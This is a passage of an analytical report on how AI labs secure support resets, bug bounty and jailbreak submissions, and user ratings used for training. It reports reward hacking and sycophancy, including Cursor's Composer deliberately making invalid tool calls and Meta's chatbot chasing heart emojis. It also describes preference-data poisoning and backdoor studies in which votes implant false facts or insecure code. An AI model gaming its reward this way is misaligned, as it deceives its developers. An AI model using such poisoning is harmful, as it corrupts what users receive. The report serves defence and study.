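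Anthropic's check of account and payment details may be adequate when the worst outcome is a cancelled subscription, but it would be too weak for handing over the account. For a reset, the lab can require something that never appears in a ticket, such as a recovery code or approval from a device where the user is still logged in. It can also notify the old email address and wait a day or two before the reset. Contractors, or an AI phone agent, can collect the request while a small team inside the lab approves it. Some genuine users who have lost both their phone and their recovery codes will wait longer or lose their accounts for good, and for most of them this is worse than the theft it prevents. The lab can reasonably limit the strictest rules to accounts that give access to an organisation's data or can be used to spend a lot of money.

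Employees' accounts need an even stricter rule. If a customer support agent could reset an OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account, an attacker might bribe the agent or fool them over the phone, and so gain access to the internal code that Hacktron's researchers reached only by exploiting two flaws. OpenAI has not said whether its support staff can reset these accounts. A lab can prevent this by excluding employees' accounts from its customer support tools and having its own security staff reset them, preferably after seeing the employee on video or in the office.

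## Bug bounties and red-team submissions

Bug bounty reports always contain secrets a thief could use, because their purpose is to explain how to break into a product, while support tickets contain them only by chance. Red-team submissions carry the same risk as bug bounty reports.

### From submission to disclosure

GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, the code-hosting company's public instructions for staff, describes a typical path for a report. HackerOne, the platform that also hosts Anthropic's programme, checks the report first. A GitLab engineer reviews that check and closes duplicates, complaints about intended features, and anything outside the programme's rules. If the flaw is real, the engineer scores its severity, copies the report into GitLab's issue tracker, sets a due date and notifies the relevant colleagues. By then both companies hold a copy, and HackerOne analysts, security engineers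 and product developers can all read it.

Someone also has to reproduce the flaw to confirm that it exists. According to Elastic's *Agents vs. agents*, a senior engineer at the search software company spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report and often has to set up a copy of the product to test the claim. Elastic follows the submitter's instructions on a temporary machine that has no access to the archive of other reports and shuts down after 30 minutes, so hostile instructions would damage only that machine.

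The developers then fix the flaw, the company pays, and the researcher can usually publish once users have had time to update. These steps can be weeks apart. OpenAI fixed its login within a day of Hacktron's report but paid the reward more than five weeks later.

Disclosure takes longest when the faulty code belongs to someone else. *Before you file that AI bug report, OpenAI has some advice* (Otto, 2026) reports a recent case described by Michael Aiello, OpenAI's cyber executive in residence. A partner organisation found a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and OpenAI worked with the PHP Foundation to confirm it, write a fix and coordinate the release with a broad group of organisations. Aiello admitted that this had not gone perfectly. Every organisation that joins such an effort learns about the flaw before the public can protect itself.

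A report of an unfixed flaw saves an attacker most of the work. It gives the flaw's location and a tested way to exploit it, and no patch is available yet. If the flaw is in a service that the lab runs itself, such as ChatGPT, the report loses most of its value once the lab repairs the service. If the flaw is in a tool that people install, such as Claude Code, the report stays useful to attackers for as long as some people run the old version.

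AI is probably changing which reports are worth stealing. Kara Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, says AI is good at finding familiar types of bugs at scale but less reliable when a weakness depends on how a business operates, such as a refund process open to abuse. *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026) quotes her as saying that 72% of researchers in the company's survey called such flaws their fastest-growing category. An attacker with a good model can find routine bugs without a stolen archive, but would have more trouble finding the unusual ones without it.

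### The HackerOne insider of 2022

In June 2022 a HackerOne customer told the platform that it had received a suspicious report through another channel. The report looked like a duplicate, and although two researchers often find the same flaw, the customer doubted that this was a coincidence. HackerOne investigated and concluded that one of its employees had been reading researchers' reports and anonymously sending their contents to the affected companies, hoping to collect a second bounty.

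According to The Stack, the employee had access to the reports from 4 April to 23 June and contacted seven customers. HackerOne identified a likely culprit within 11 hours of hearing the customer's detailed concerns, cut off their access within 24 hours, and dismissed the employee on 30 June. Security Affairs reports that HackerOne checked its access logs for the reports that customers suspected someone had reused, and found that only one employee had opened all of them. The employee had also created a fake researcher account on the platform and received bounties in a handful of cases.

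HackerOne quickly identified the employee from its logs, but only after the customer raised the alarm, when the misuse could have been going on for eleven weeks. Okta also learned of its 2023 breach from its customers. HackerOne's co-founder Alex Rice rejected the suggestion that too many employees could see the database, saying that this access was central to the employee's daily job. The employee therefore didn't need to break into anything, and neither did the support agents who were bribed at Coinbase.

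HackerOne identified the accused employee only by the online name "rzlr". A Twitter account with that name accused the company of making "baseless claims" and of ignoring a serious problem that the account's owner had reported. The Stack could not confirm that these posts were about the same affair, but thought the timing strongly suggested it.

Sage, which makes business software, avoided paying twice for the same finding because it accepted reports through a single channel. A researcher wrote to the company on 9 May, and Sage replied that it could consider a bounty only for reports made through HackerOne. The report submitted there duplicated an older one by another researcher, so Sage paid nothing. A company that negotiates with everyone who emails it has no archive of earlier reports to check a claim against.

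This insider had to contact the victims to collect bounties, and one of them noticed. Someone who took the same job to pass reports to a government or a criminal group would have contacted nobody. HackerOne might then have received no tip, and its logs would have shown an analyst opening reports for work. To catch that person, a platform has to detect unusual reading as it happens, for example by asking why an analyst opened a report that wasn't assigned to them.

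### Google's pause in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting new reports of product vulnerabilities through its Open Source Software Vulnerability Reward Program. The programme covers Google's open-source code, including the Go programming language and the Angular web framework, according to Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. It began in August 2022 and has paid between $100 and $31,337 per report.

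Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, writes that Google has suspended the programme until 2027, but the pause Google announced is narrower. Google still accepts supply-chain reports, which concern ways to tamper with how software is built or distributed, and the pause does not affect reports submitted before the cut-off. Some flaws in cloud-related projects still qualify under another programme, as do flaws in projects closely linked to Google's AI products. Google would therefore probably still accept a report like Pillar Security's on Gemini CLI, where a stranger could have altered the released software. Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027 but has not promised to reopen the programme then.

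Google's stated reason was "a significant rise in automated submissions, the vast majority of which are not valid". It had warned of this in March, by which time it had seen a "massive surge" of AI-generated reports (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Some contained invented explanations of how an attacker could trigger a flaw. Others identified real coding mistakes, but in code that never runs or where the mistake hardly matters for security. Google responded by demanding stronger proof for some reports and dropping rewards for certain lower-tier flaws.

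CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) reported in March that Google would no longer accept AI-generated submissions, but in the statement it quotes, Google asks only for "higher-quality proof". Six months later, asking for better proof had clearly not been enough. Such a rule deters people who read the rules and care about their reputation, but anyone else can have a model write something that looks like proof, and an engineer still has to open the report to find out that it isn't.

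Other programmes had closed earlier in the year. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, suspended their paid bounty in January, and the software company Nextcloud paused its own in April, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. The Internet Bug Bounty also stopped taking new reports, according to SecurityWeek.

### How invalid reports hide real ones

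The organisations that receive the reports have published figures on the increase.

| Organisation | Reports received |
|---|---|
| HackerOne | More than double after new AI models came out in February 2026 |
| Bugcrowd | More than quadruple during three weeks in March 2026 |
| Microsoft | Ten times as many as before, around 10,000 a month |
| Elastic | Over 1,390 in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 together |

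The HackerOne figure comes from Lee, the company's head of operations, in *Navigating the AI Wave*. The Microsoft figure comes from a conference talk that Ellis (2026) describes in *Needle problem?*. Ellis helped build the triage queues at Bugcrowd, the platform OpenAI uses.

Ellis points out that obvious nonsense is quick to close. False reports that look plausible take longer, because a skilled person has to disprove them. At Microsoft, the share of reports that end with nothing to fix has fallen from a peak of 42% to 24%, but the work they create has still grown enormously. An engineer needs at least an hour to establish that a reported problem doesn't exist. If that applies to all of these reports, 2,400 a month take at least 2,400 hours, roughly the full-time work of 15 people.

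A surge in submissions can leave real flaws unchecked even if the share of real reports stays the same. Suppose a team can check 100 reports a week and receives 80, of which 20 describe real flaws. It checks them all. If ten times as many arrive, with the same share of real ones, the team checks 100 of the 800 and finds about 25 real flaws, while about 175 others wait. Even though nobody has attacked the team and it finds more flaws than before, its backlog grows every week.

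The delay is more dangerous than it used to be. Lee says that several researchers now run AI scanners on the same public code and submit the same findings. If several researchers can find a flaw this way in one month, an attacker can also find it while the report waits in the queue.

The team can work faster by dismissing reports more readily, but it will then reject some real ones. Bugcrowd designed its queues to avoid that mistake above almost everything else. Ellis still thinks this is right, because when a team wrongly rejects a report, it misses the bug, the researcher learns that reporting isn't worth the effort, and the flaw remains for the next person to find, "who might not be the reporting type". Something similar happened to Cline's users when an attacker exploited a flaw after the company had left a report about it unanswered for weeks.

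People in the field disagree about how bad the reports are. Google calls the vast majority of automated submissions to its programme invalid. Aiello, whose company sells the models that help write such reports, says that most of those reaching open-source maintainers are "likely real bugs of some degree", and that the question is whether they are worth a maintainer's time. Both may be describing much the same kinds of reports, because Google's rules don't count a coding mistake in code that never runs as a vulnerability, while Aiello counts it as a real bug.

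OpenAI offers its own programme as an alternative. Its partners look for flaws in open-source projects, write and test fixes, and coordinate with the maintainers. Maintainers have accepted 458 of 661 patches (69%). They still have to review each finished patch, but this is far less work than checking an unverified claim.

### AI triage on the receiving side

Platforms now use AI to sort reports, including those written with AI's help. HackerOne's software assigns each report to an analyst based on the analyst's skills, the severity of the flaw and the submitter's record. It can distinguish a trusted researcher from a new account that relies entirely on an automated tool. Other agents look for duplicates and flag urgent cases. Lee says this has cut nine manual steps to one in some cases.

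Elastic runs its own second layer, only on reports that pass HackerOne's AI. A Claude agent assesses each report in eight stages, which include checking who could realistically exploit the flaw and whether they would gain anything they don't already have. A second agent reaches its own conclusion before seeing the first agent's. If the two disagree fundamentally, the report goes straight to a person. Assessing a typical report costs about $2. Checking all 1,390 by hand would have taken roughly 700 to 1,400 hours.

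On 764 old reports with known outcomes, the system agreed with Elastic's engineers 85% of the time. Some of that agreement is easy to reach because most reports are bad. The analysis rejects roughly 70% of them, so a program that rejected everything might agree with the engineers in about two thirds of cases while missing every real flaw. In an earlier test on 300 reports, tuning raised the system's precision from 52% to 68%, so about a third of the reports it would have accepted were ones the engineers had turned down. Neither figure shows how often the system rejects a real flaw, which is a worse error than wasting time on a bad report.

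A person at Elastic therefore makes the final decision on every report. This protects against the AI's errors only if that person carefully reviews the reports the AI rejected, and the pressure to skim them will increase as the queue grows.

Elastic also treats the text of every report as a possible attack on the agent, as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI learned to do with their agents on GitHub. The agent can't send messages or approve payments. It writes its assessment to a store, and a separate program copies the assessment into an internal comment. That program holds the HackerOne credential, which the agent can't access. A report that fooled the agent completely would produce a misleading comment for an engineer to read. Elastic doesn't let the outcomes of new reports change the agent's rules automatically, so nobody can gradually teach it to accept bad reports or reject good ones.

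### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

Red-team submissions report unwanted model behavior, which is harder to define and repair than the software faults described so far. OpenAI limited what it would accept when it opened its Safety Bug Bounty to the public in March 2026.

The first of the three main areas is agents, products that act for a user, such as a browser that follows instructions. OpenAI wants reports of agents that an outsider's text can hijack, that do forbidden things on OpenAI's own website at scale, or that cause some other plausible and material harm. The second is proprietary information, including answers that reveal how a model reasons. The third is ways to get around OpenAI's account controls, such as evading a ban. A flaw that gives someone access beyond their permissions belongs in the ordinary security programme.

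The rule that an attack must work at least half the time applies only to reports of hijacked agents, and it makes them quick to check. An attack that works half the time has about a 3% chance of failing five tests in a row, so a triager can reject a claim after five failures with little risk of rejecting a valid report. An attack that works one time in ten would fail all five tests 59% of the time.

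Under this rule, OpenAI doesn't reward reports of the weaker attack, even though it would hijack about 100 agents if used against 1,000 people. A researcher who finds such an attack has a reason to improve it until it passes the threshold, and the submission then contains a more effective attack than the one they found. OpenAI could instead accept less reliable attacks with a record of many trials and pay less for them, but this would give its triagers more work.

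OpenAI's public programme excludes jailbreaks, which get a model to answer questions it should refuse. OpenAI's examples are getting a model to use rude language or to repeat what anyone could find with a search engine. The company may still pay for other flaws if they lead directly to harm and have a clear remedy. It runs private programmes for jailbreaks with serious consequences.

### Vetted programmes for biological misuse

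The most closely guarded programmes concern biology, where a model without safeguards might help someone make a weapon. They look for universal jailbreaks, meaning a single approach that works on many questions.

OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that, from an empty chat, got GPT-5 to answer ten biological and chemical safety questions without triggering the moderation system. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same amount in April for five questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the scheme a permanent private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000.

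OpenAI invites people from a vetted list of biological red-teamers, and others can apply by giving their name, affiliation and experience. Everyone admitted signs a non-disclosure agreement. Under the April terms, the agreement covers all prompts, the model's answers, the findings, and communications with the company.

Anthropic has used both open and closed formats to test its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check conversations for dangerous material. In the first test, according to Anthropic, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. A week-long challenge followed in February 2025. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Four teams found universal, near-universal or multiple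 jailbreaks and received $55,000 between them.

| Programme | Who could take part | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5, 2025 | Invited experts and accepted applicants | $25,000 for one prompt that worked on all ten questions, $10,000 for doing it with several |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, from April 2026 | Invited experts and accepted applicants | $25,000 for the first prompt that worked on all five questions |
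| OpenAI's permanent programme, from July 2026 | Accepted applicants | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Researchers who tried a demonstration version | $55,000 in total |
| Anthropic, until 18 May 2025 | Invited researchers, who could apply for an invitation | Up to $25,000 |

Anthropic said it made the last of these programmes invite-only so that it could give timely feedback on submissions. When that programme ended, participants moved to a new one that tested the filters on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats.

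A successful bug bounty or red-team submission contains a method for getting past a model's safeguards, and probably also the dangerous answers that the method produced. Fixing the safeguard makes the method less useful, but the answers remain just as dangerous. The method might also still work on another company's model, or on an older one that is still in use. The lab therefore needs to protect its archive of these reports even after it has dealt with every case, whereas most reports of website vulnerabilities are harmless once the site is fixed.

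The labs have published little about what they do with individual submissions. Anthropic trained the first classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules about what Claude may help with. The rules allow school chemistry, for instance, but not making certain chemical weapons. These classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. HackerOne says the February challenge helped Anthropic validate and strengthen them. It is not clear from either account whether participants' own prompts went into the training data. OpenAI says its biological bounty is meant to strengthen its safeguards but doesn't explain how.

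A clearer example comes from SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks and had a formal arrangement to test OpenAI's newest flagship model before its release on 17 November. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes testing an early version with the outer filters switched off, to see what the model would refuse unaided. The model rarely refused a set of requests about evading biological screening. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. After its report, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in the set even without the filters. The versions with all safeguards in place had refused throughout, so ordinary users were probably never exposed, but without this finding OpenAI would have been relying on a single layer of protection.

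### The dispute over openness

Lee's data support the case for restricting who may report. Public programmes have suffered more from the flood of bad reports than private ones, because anyone with a scanning tool can join. Since a bad report takes almost no effort to send but an hour of an expert's time to review, an open queue puts most of the burden on the recipient.

Ellis accepts restrictions as a temporary measure but considers them the wrong long-term answer. A real flaw is a risk to users whoever finds it, and he thinks companies should fix the overloaded middle stages of the process instead of restricting who can submit reports. Experience with the labs supports his view. Adnan Khan, who warned Cline, was an independent researcher, and the Hacktron team came from a small firm. A rule that accepted only established names might have excluded researchers like them. HackerOne's practice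 of ranking reports by the sender's record is a better compromise than exclusion, provided that somebody also reads reports from newcomers. The company says it uses the same data to spot promising newcomers.

Biology is different because a successful test can leave the tester with dangerous information. Vetting testers beforehand makes sense, even if it loses some good ones. The number lost is unknown because people who decide not to apply leave no record. The February 2025 challenge suggests that a large crowd can find flaws, but it doesn't show whether the four successful teams would have passed vetting. OpenAI's question about affiliation may put off capable people who work alone. A lab could avoid this by letting them qualify through results on harmless test questions.

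People who run submission queues broadly support requiring proof, with good reason. Anthropic requires a working demonstration, and Google's experience in March shows what kind of reports arrive without one. But some honest people notice a fault and can't turn it into an attack. Requiring proof also gives researchers a reason to go further into a system than they need to, as Hacktron's team did when it entered employees' accounts. A more complete demonstration also makes the report more useful to anyone who steals it. A lab can reduce the last two problems by telling researchers where to stop and promising to judge the severity itself.

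The case for secrecy is strongest where a leak could contribute to a weapon. A lab can't retract a working biological jailbreak once someone has posted it, and a repair may take weeks. But OpenAI's terms also cover findings and communications. Read literally, they would stop a participant from telling anyone that a safeguard failed, or that OpenAI ignored the warning. Researchers work partly for reputation, which they build by publishing. SecureBio's report shows that a tester can describe a failure, its date and the repair without revealing the method. OpenAI could allow bounty participants to do the same after a fixed period, and publish the number of successful submissions.

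The remaining disagreement is about the size of rewards. OpenAI has raised its rewards since Trent criticised the size of Hacktron's award, and an exceptional critical flaw can now earn up to $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). The company also plans a security sprint with outside researchers who use AI (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*). Payouts across HackerOne were 26% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier.

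Higher rewards also attract more people who send in whatever a model produces, which is the best argument for cutting rewards. Programmes are increasingly paying more for rare findings and less for common ones, and Sprague expects it to become harder to earn money from routine findings. Google paid a record $17.1 million across its programmes in 2025 and expected to pay more in 2026, even though it was lowering some individual rewards. Paying more for rare findings is a sensible way to find flaws, but a researcher who would once have reported a medium-sized flaw may now keep, publish or sell it. Nobody has published good figures on how often that happens.

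Scope raises a similar problem. A company can't give strangers permission to attack someone else's servers, so it has good reason not to invite tests of a forum that another firm hosts. It still shouldn't ignore the results of such a test, and OpenAI didn't ignore Hacktron's. Separating permission to test from acceptance of reports would also help with biological jailbreaks. A user who discovers one by accident shouldn't have to apply to a private programme and sign an agreement before telling the lab. Anthropic's 2025 arrangement limited testing to invited participants but didn't turn such users away, because it had a separate way to report universal jailbreaks.

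## User ratings that train the model

If a lab trains its model on user ratings, such as a thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer, those ratings can change how the model answers everyone else. Software gathers the ratings, and a lab with hundreds of millions of users collects far more than its staff could check. By contrast, a specialist has to read a bug bounty report, and normally a red-team submission, before it changes anything at the lab. The trust boundary for ratings lies between the stored ratings and the training run, and a hostile user can send ratings across it without breaking into any system.

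### How a rating becomes a score

Preference feedback is users' judgements of a model's answers that a lab uses for training. People rate only a tiny share of the answers they get, but training needs a score for every new answer the model tries. Labs therefore use a second model, called a reward model, that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number predicting how much people would like the answer.

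Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person preferred. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard formula for turning two scores into a prediction:

P(A is preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are the two answers, r(x, A) is the reward model's score for answer A, and P is the probability that a person would choose A. σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference z into a number between 0 and 1, and e is a constant of about 2.718. If both answers have the same score, P is 50%. If A scores two points more than B, P is about 88%, and if A scores two points less, P is about 12%. Training adjusts the reward model until it gives a high probability to the choices people actually made.

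The lab then has the chatbot write answers, scores them with the reward model, and trains the chatbot to give more answers like the high-scoring ones. The reward model applies what it learned from one person's vote to prompts that person never saw, so the vote also affects the answers other users get.

A reward model can learn from a thumbs-up even though the user has seen only one answer and has nothing to compare it with. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model on the heart emoji that people can attach to its chatbot's replies. Only about 0.1% of replies received a heart, so Meta raised the share of such replies to 10% in a training set of a million examples. This gave each heart far more influence than its share of the traffic would suggest.

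Some methods train the chatbot directly, without a reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) uses single answers marked good or bad, so it is better suited to thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Ratings can make a deployed model behave worse even when every user is honest. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

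The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. OpenAI said this may have contributed to the model's sycophancy, along with changes to how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It also had some evidence that memory can make sycophancy worse, but not that it generally does.

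OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put more of the blame on feedback, saying the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The later account is more detailed and names more causes, but OpenAI called even that an early assessment. Neither account gives the result of training with the ratings alone, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the change the ratings caused.

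Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. The user trial was a weak check for sycophancy because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model that had learned to collect approval was likely to score well on those.

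Meta had similar trouble on a smaller scale when Han and colleagues trained two versions of a chatbot with different weights on the predicted hearts and tested them on real users. The version with the smaller weight received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline, and the version with the larger weight received 28% more. Both became less helpful and less safe by Meta's measures, and the version with the larger weight lost more helpfulness. Too much of this training also taught the model to end conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often leave a heart when they say goodbye. This is reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted.

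### Attackers who control the data

Research on deliberate poisoning began with attackers who had more power than a ChatGPT user. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, imagined a dishonest annotator whom the lab relies on to write prompts and choose the better of two answers. The annotator tries to plant a backdoor, a hidden phrase that switches off the model's refusals. Corrupting 0.5% of the data cut the reward model's accuracy at recognising harmful answers from 75% to 44% when the phrase was present. But getting the backdoor into the finished chatbot required corrupting about 5% of the data, because the attacker could not write the model's answers and the second stage of training diluted the effect.

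*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who can also write the answers and insert them into a public dataset that developers might download. By supplying 1–5% of the data, the attacker could make the model speak well or badly of a chosen company or group more often. In most tests, such remarks became twice as frequent after a single round of training.

*POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 models using an attacker who could edit 3–5% of the preference data. When the attacker tried to make the model mention a particular brand or political topic, average success ranged from under 1% to over 80%. Larger models were not reliably safer. For instance, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 was much easier to influence than the 7-billion one. A lab therefore can't use results from small models to determine whether its frontier model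 is vulnerable.

Most work in 2026 still assumes that the attacker supplies training data. *DPOison-VL* (2026) extends this assumption to models that interpret images. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) includes a DPO test in which a tenth of the preference pairs taught two models to criticise AI when a certain kind of subject came up. Both models learned to prefer the attacker's answer on nearly all the poisoned pairs, but on new prompts the attack worked only 30% of the time for one model and 7% for the other.

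These studies are relevant to a lab that buys or downloads data. They are less relevant to the public feedback channel, where a user can write any prompt but the model writes the answer, so the user's ratings can reinforce only what the model has already produced.

### What one user's votes changed

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether that restriction is enough to protect a model. They simulated one ordinary user who could send prompts and vote on the answers but had no access to the training data. Their main target was Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it with KTO and cross-checked their results on Qwen 2.5-7B. In the standard setup, the attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples. The other 1,800 came from a public dataset that stood in for other users' feedback.

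The votes made the model accept invented facts about a fictional animal, repeat false financial news, and write code with a known security weakness.

| What the votes promoted | Choosing it in multiple-choice tests | Producing it in free answers |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about a fictional animal | 5% before, 51% or 65% after, depending on the version of the attack | No effect in the standard setup |
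| False financial news | 34% before, about 81% after | No effect in the standard setup |
| Insecure code | 53% after | 60% of solutions |

The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly moved. A lab that checked only general ability would have seen nothing wrong.

The multiple-choice tests overstated the danger to users because they gave the model both statements, and it only had to choose the false one. When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions about the animal or the financial news, the model reverted to its prior knowledge, even when the attacker supplied 40% of up to 5,000 examples. In a preliminary run where the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 examples, false content appeared in 16% of answers, but no single user of a popular chatbot could plausibly supply half of its feedback.

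Insecure code is the most worrying of the three because it appeared in freely generated answers after only 200 hostile examples. The researchers explain that the model could already write the insecure version, so the votes only had to make it more common, whereas a new fact has to replace something the model has already learned. This explanation fits the results, though it is based on one type of weakness.

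In the same study, when the attacker had direct access to the training data, again with a tenth of 2,000 examples, the model chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice tests and repeated it in 93% of free answers. With votes alone, the figures for the fictional animal were at most 65% and roughly zero. Keeping outsiders from writing training examples is therefore a useful defence, even if it does not stop every attack.

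The training method matters too. With DPO, Hillel and colleagues report a rate of 11% on multiple-choice questions, measured relative to the model before any fine-tuning, and 5% in free answers. They call these effects comparable to those of KTO, but the KTO rates in the table are much higher, at 51% and 65%. Still, the results show that the weakness isn't unique to KTO.

Adding honest feedback did little to weaken the attack. In the financial news test, the researchers mixed the attacker's examples with honest ones at a ratio of 1 to 100, and the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. The effect seemed to depend mainly on the number of hostile examples, and 100 were enough for a statistically significant result. The researchers suggest that honest votes on other subjects do little to cancel hostile ones because they push the model in many directions, while the hostile votes all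 push it in the same one. But 100 hostile examples would have made up only 0.01% of Meta's million-example training set, about a hundredth of the smallest share in that test, and nobody has published a comparable experiment at that scale.

Hillel and colleagues also tested only a few topics, on small open models, without the filters and other safeguards a commercial lab may have. They built data to resemble a user's votes instead of voting through a live product. They showed that a user's votes can implant specific content in a model if the votes reach training unchecked, but not that anyone could do this to ChatGPT or Claude.

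*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that participants can benefit from misreporting their preferences in two training methods designed for people whose preferences differ. In one of these methods, a single dishonest participant can, in the worst case, make the outcome almost arbitrarily bad. The paper does not estimate how common such cases are.

The clearest evidence that attackers would try to manipulate user ratings comes from email. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, writes that advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam messages to Gmail as "not spam" in the hope of retraining its filter to let their mail through. Google saw at least four large campaigns of this kind between late November 2017 and early 2018. A company that wants a chatbot to recommend its product, or a group that wants insecure code in other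 people's software, has a comparable motive. Nobody appears to have published a report of a confirmed campaign against a lab's ratings, but labs would be the first to know of one and have little reason to announce it.

### Products that learn from behaviour

Labs have traditionally used feedback in batches and released a new model every few months, but the coding tool Cursor needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of its autocomplete model and collect the data for the next. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how the model, which handles more than 400 million requests a day, learns from whether programmers accept its suggestions. In a simplified version of the scheme, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected score for a suggestion is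 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 25%, so the model learns to show nothing when it is less confident than that.

In March 2026, according to Daily Dose of DS, Cursor described a similar system for Composer, its coding agent. Cursor's *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, says the company can release a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor tracks signals such as whether the agent's changes stay in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied reply. It tests each new version before release.

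Composer soon learned to exploit this system in two ways. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent made an invalid request to one of its tools, so the agent learned to make such requests deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, avoiding a bad score. It also learned to ask the user questions instead of making risky changes, since it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the second problem through monitoring and fixed both. The first problem shows that a rule for discarding feedback examples can teach the model to produce more of them.

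Neither of Cursor's accounts discusses malicious users. Faking behaviour is probably harder than clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, since an attacker has to use the product, and the volume of honest data is enormous. But an automatic five-hour cycle gives staff very little time to notice a coordinated campaign before the next version is trained on it.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) presents a way to train a model without ratings, using users' ordinary follow-up messages, such as complaints or corrections. Models trained this way on real conversations followed instructions better and lost no other abilities. If labs adopt the method, any conversation a user allows them to train on could influence the model as a rating does, and limits that cover only the thumbs buttons will miss most of the feedback.

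Ordinary messages are also easy to misread. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small models every night on the attempts that a judge considered successful. When simulated shoppers gave up politely, one automatic judge took their remarks as signs of success. Three of the five models that relied on this judge collapsed after the first night. In a customer service test, a better judge read the reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it approved were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. The customers could not see whether the agent had completed the task. Users who don't know that an answer is false or that code is insecure are in the same position, so developers can't rely on honest votes to outweigh hostile ones.

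### Capping each account

A lab can start by limiting how many ratings it uses from any one account. Suppose a single account supplied 200 of the 10,000 ratings the lab plans to train on, or 2%. If the lab uses at most five ratings per account, it discards 195 of the 200. The account's share falls to 5 / 9,805, or about 0.05%, assuming no other account was over the limit.

The drop from 200 ratings to five probably matters more than the drop in percentage, because dilution helped little in Hillel and colleagues' experiment. For the same reason, a lab can't rely on its size for protection. If it collected ten times as many honest ratings and set no cap, the account's share would fall to about 0.2%, but all 200 hostile ratings would remain.

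A lab that trains on a year's feedback also needs to cap each user's ratings across the whole training set, because a limit of five a week still lets a patient user contribute 200 in 40 weeks. The drawback is that the cap discards most of the ratings from the most active honest users. Bursztein suggests a less strict version, in which each further rating from the same user counts for less.

A cap on ratings per account does little against someone who has many accounts. An attacker with 40 accounts can submit five ratings from each and get back to 200 ratings and a 2% share without any account exceeding the limit. Free accounts are easy to obtain in bulk. *The War Against Spam*, an early paper on Gmail, reports that spammers used programs to open thousands of accounts, and paid people to solve the puzzles meant to prevent this or tricked them into doing so. Bursztein adds that limits of this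 kind have fuelled a black market in accounts.

The lab can make it harder for an attacker to cast many votes by counting only accounts that are several months old, have a verified phone number or pay for a subscription. This also excludes many honest people. A model trained only on paying customers' ratings will reflect their tastes, which may differ from those of most free users. A reasonable compromise is to accept everyone's ratings but give new and unverified accounts less weight, and to treat accounts that share a payment card or network address as one.

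### Filtering, delay, tests and rollback

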